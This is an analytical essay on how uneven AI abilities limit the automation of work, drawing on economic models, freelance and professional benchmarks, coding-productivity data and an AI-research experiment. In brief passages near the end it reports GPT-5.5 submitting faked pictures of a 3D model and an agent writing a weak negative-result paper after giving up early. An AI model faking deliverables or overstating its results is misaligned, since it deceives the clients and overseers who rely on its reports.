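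In Davidson's model, the pace of progress can change. As AI becomes more useful, companies invest more in it, and AI systems take over some of the research that improves them. Both effects shorten the time needed to cross a given gap. A slowdown in investment or in the supply of computing power would lengthen it.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, is a model of the whole economy that uses similar ideas. It combines AI development driven by growing compute, task automation, and economic growth, and investment responds to expected returns. The share of tasks that AI can perform rises with effective compute, and users can change how much effective compute full automation requires.

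Both models are useful for working out what a narrow or wide spread would imply, but they aren't evidence of how wide the spread is. They place all tasks on one scale of effective compute, which amounts to assuming step 4. The person running the model then chooses how far apart the tasks are, which largely settles step 5. A task that needs a kind of data nobody has collected, or a training method nobody has invented, doesn't fit naturally on such a scale.

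### General methods against separate obstacles

Davidson's framework contains the main reasons to expect the remaining gaps to close together. In it, a single resource, effective compute, improves performance on every task, and investment grows as the payoff from automating the remaining tasks becomes clearer. Recent evidence partly fits this. Pretraining and reinforcement learning work in many domains, and Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved in most types of job at once. People also invest in fixing specific weaknesses once they notice them, and developers may be able to fix several at the same time.

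Gaps that developers start working on at the same time may still close years apart. Suppose developers begin work on ten gaps today, and each takes an independent length of time, anywhere from one to five years with equal probability. The average gap closes after three years, but on average the first closes after 1.4 years and the last after 4.6. Extra money brings the dates closer only if it speeds up the slowest projects most, which is hard when those projects depend on slow feedback. A developer can check millions of programs in a day, but the results of a business strategy may take years to appear.

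Burnham gives the opposing case in Epoch AI's analysis. If the abilities behind the scores are mostly separate, developers get little help from generalisation, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". He leans towards this view but doesn't claim to have settled the question. He also cites Steve Newman, who thinks much depends on how far developers can get just by adding an enormous number of tasks to the training data.

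Differences in growth rates are some of the best evidence that the gaps will close at different times. METR found a doubling time of about 20 months for self-driving. If self-driving and a domain that doubles every four months both needed six more doublings, the faster domain would finish in two years and self-driving in ten. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds a smaller spread among language model benchmarks. It replaces the single ECI score with four abilities and compares each with human performance. Models have already passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agent tasks around the summer of 2026. If their fluid intelligence followed a straight-line trend, they would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the analysis's ten runs settled on a different solution, which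 moves these dates by anything from a few months to years.

Separate obstacles don't have to cause long delays, however, because developers can work on many of them in parallel. Scores can rise quickly even when the improvement seems specific, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Burnham himself expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally as long as growth and investment let developers pay for the work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions for new models also suggest that developers have left few large gaps among the abilities that popular benchmarks measure.

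As long as investment is growing, both positions therefore predict much the same benchmark results. They disagree about tasks that receive little investment or have no suitable data. If most progress comes from general methods, models should improve on these tasks along with the rest, even if they start from a lower level, whereas progress should stall if developers have to invest in each improvement separately. Burnham's proposed test on unusual tasks could help to settle this if researchers kept the tasks private and repeated the test over several generations of models. Until such results exist, it is reasonable to expect the gaps on self-contained text tasks to close together within a few years, but no comparable evidence supports expecting the same for all the work that models still fail to do.

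## What uneven abilities mean for automating work

A lasting gap in AI's abilities matters more when the rest of the work depends on the unsolved tasks. Suppose AI can do 95 of 100 tasks. If each task is a different customer's order, the business loses five orders, and the average is a fair summary. But if a single product needs all 100 tasks, people still have to do five of them before the business can sell it. Step 6 of the argument, that automation won't stall on a few tasks, is hardest to defend when tasks are connected in this way.

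### How a small slow part limits a whole job

Take a job of 100 hours in which AI makes 95 hours of the work ten times faster and leaves five hours untouched. The 95 hours shrink to 9.5, so the job takes 14.5 hours and is 6.9 times faster. If AI makes the same part a hundred times faster, the job takes 5.95 hours and is 16.8 times faster. Even if that part took no time at all, five hours would remain, so the whole job can never become more than 20 times faster. With u for the untouched share of the time and s for the speed-up of the rest, the general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

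speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

| Untouched share of the time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 5 hours that AI doesn't speed up matter more as it gets faster at the other 95. When AI is ten times faster on the 95 hours, doubling its speed saves 4.75 hours, while halving the 5 hours saves 2.5. When AI is a hundred times faster, doubling its speed saves less than half an hour, while halving the 5 hours still saves 2.5 hours.

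Even with this bottleneck, a twentyfold speed-up would transform most occupations. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that the unautomated part stays at five hours. If someone has to spend another five hours checking the AI's output, the maximum speed-up falls from twentyfold to tenfold.

### When tasks depend on one another

Economists call tasks complements when doing one of them well makes the others more valuable. The best-known model of this is the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a summary by the economist David Autor, in which the failure of any one step makes the whole production process fail, and making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*,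 Imas gives the example of a cook, who has to follow every step in a recipe.

In the O-ring model, the quality of a finished product is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a product needs ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. An AI system that scores 1.0 on nine tasks and 0.3 on the tenth averages 0.93, but the product's quality is only 0.3. A system that scores 0.93 on all ten has the same average, but the product's quality is 0.48. The model assumes that every task is necessary and that excellent work on one can't make up for poor work on another. That is reasonable for a bridge design but less so for a newsletter, where readers will forgive a dull paragraph.

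*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. In an invented example, the worker has 40 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Ten hours on each gives an output of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 6, the worker can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 14,200, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

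Many forecasts of job losses rate how exposed each task in an occupation is to AI and then average the ratings. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because automating some tasks can raise the value of the ones people still do, and so raise their pay. Their result requires that workers can move their time to the remaining tasks and that the extra time improves the work.

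Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Below 1, tasks are complements, and an unlimited supply of one of them raises output only by a limited factor. If θ is the task's share of the value of output, then in the standard version of such models

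largest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0.5, this limit is 1/(1 − θ). A task with a 2% share could raise output by only about 2%, however cheap AI made the task. Tasks with a combined share of 95% could raise output up to twentyfold, the same limit as in the 100-hour job. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1 and that the tasks automated next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. From US data they estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the main benefit of automation comes from moving tasks to machines that keep improving. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate strongly only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

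How long that takes is disputed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a projection from the Jones and Tonetti paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, says that annual growth rises to 13% by that year in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they expect automation to happen earlier. The answer also depends on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks, so the existence of weak links doesn't settle the disagreement.

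### Working around the hard task

All these models keep the list of tasks fixed, but firms can change it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence of steps, in which a firm may let AI run several neighbouring steps without a break. Suppose AI is weakest at the middle step of three. A person can do that step in ten minutes, but handing the work over and back takes another ten. If the AI's version needs 15 minutes of corrections later, the firm saves five minutes by leaving the step to the AI, even though people are still better at it. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which fits this account.

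Firms can also drop the hard task and sell something simpler. If customers accept a product that needs only half of the untouched work in the 100-hour job, the limit rises from 20 to 40. Self-service checkouts, for example, gave customers part of the cashier's job instead of automating it. Tasks are therefore probably easier to replace across a whole industry over several years than they look in any one workplace today.

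This reply is weaker where customers are paying for the hard task itself, or where a law or contract requires it. A client who pays an engineer to take responsibility for a design won't accept drawings that no engineer will take responsibility for. Reorganising also takes time and management, and AI may be bad at management too.

### Benchmarks based on paid work

Two benchmarks come much closer to jobs than exam questions do, and their results in October 2025 gave very different impressions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and scores had been rising roughly linearly.

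*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, such as an architectural design, an animated video or a small computer game. The researchers bought past work from freelancers and kept 240 projects, each with the original brief, the input files and the finished product. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

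Results on GDPval and the RLI differ partly because each freelance project in the RLI combines many tasks, and one bad component can ruin the whole project. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. The two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. The rare successes on the RLI were mostly in audio, images, writing and charts for the web, whereas GDPval covers office occupations more broadly.

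The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results. The number of projects in the table is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
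| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, but not all of the gain came from the models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the newest three models worked with a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. The article gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, but this was the first published figure and covered only 218 of the projects.

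General capability broadly predicts these results, since the strongest recent models rank highest, but it doesn't predict them closely among the lower scorers. Gemini 3 Pro, from the family that led on nineteen benchmarks at its launch, completed fewer projects than the older Grok 4, although a difference of two projects could easily be chance. Chance could also explain the differences among the earlier models, nearly all of which scored within a few points of zero, so a correlation between the RLI and the ECI would mean little for them. A better test would need more models with scores well above zero.

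In a third comparison, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average. This doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use, because a research plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless if it addresses the wrong question.

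### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark has to give every model the same task and produce a score at reasonable cost, which excludes much ordinary work. Long projects are expensive to run and mark, so most benchmarks avoid them. The RLI projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in comparable earlier benchmarks, and a few took over 100 hours. But each project still starts from a fixed set of files and ends with one delivery, so none involves maintaining the result for a year.

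Unclear goals are just as difficult to include. Each RLI brief contains enough information to finish the project, whereas real clients often find out what they want only when they see a draft. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and the professional benchmark APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

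The RLI includes almost no work that involves interacting with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose value can only be judged later, such as improving a website's position in search results. A perfect score on the RLI would therefore not show that an AI system can do these kinds of work.

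The largest omission is work that software can't score, because an automatic scorer can supply both the benchmark result and the reward for reinforcement learning. Tasks without one are harder to measure and train for, so the unmeasured tasks are likely to include many that models do worst. For the RLI, Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. According to 新智元, when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges instead of people, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which could be detected only by opening the 3D model itself.

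### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents write and edit it under supervision. The middle column shows predictions from the model they fitted to the autocomplete results, recalculated here from their formula.

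| Stage of production | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | – | 741% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Adding the effect of autonomous agents, which work on a task alone, brings the total increase to about 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. This slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases, because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves and so count as adding nothing to releases. Without them, commits increase by about 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

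In the fitted model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort such as reviewing. If the earlier output grows by a factor A, the stage's own output grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The best fit has θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes the stages strong complements. For autocomplete, A is 3.28 at the first step, so the number of files grows by a factor of 1.54. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the column. With these values, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

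That limit is much tighter than any in the 100-hour job because the model keeps human effort at every later stage fixed, so a developer in the model who saves an hour of typing can't spend it on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised, and 0.25 is better read as a description of how developers work now than as a fixed property of software development. The interactive agents already did better at the middle stages than the model predicts from extra code alone. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer tools help directly with later stages and that the bottleneck is moving closer to the release.

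The pattern may have explanations other than human bottlenecks. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates line counts, though this can't explain why releases increased less than commits. Releases also lag behind the writing of code, and their increase built up gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it. Each release may contain more than it used to, which a count would miss. Some developers may also use the tools for experiments they don't intend to publish. And people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at the adoption of Docker, a tool without AI, and found a long-run increase in commits of 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

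After an app is released, it still has to find users. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before the coding agents of 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no more time for apps than before. If users' time is the limit, neither better coding nor better reviewing will remove it.

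### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the expected data. The agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with additional computing power and $3,000 to spend on the model.

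The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors then reviewed the papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and the writing.

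The logs show that the agent in the data project tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

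Several features of the experiment, rather than a general lack of research judgement, could explain the rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A software fault forced 19 restarts over the two runs, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The instructions required a paper and offered no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

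None of these explanations fully explains the results. Review scores at such conferences are known to vary widely, but scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and that agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. More fundamentally, no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so we don't know how many competent people would also have failed.

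The experiment covered only two questions in a handful of runs, so it can't show how common such failures are, and stronger models have come out since. It also tested whether an agent could replace the researcher, not whether it could help one. If a person chose the data and decided when to abandon an idea, the same agent might save weeks of engineering. As in the 100-hour job, the overall speedup would depend on how much of the researcher's time those decisions take.
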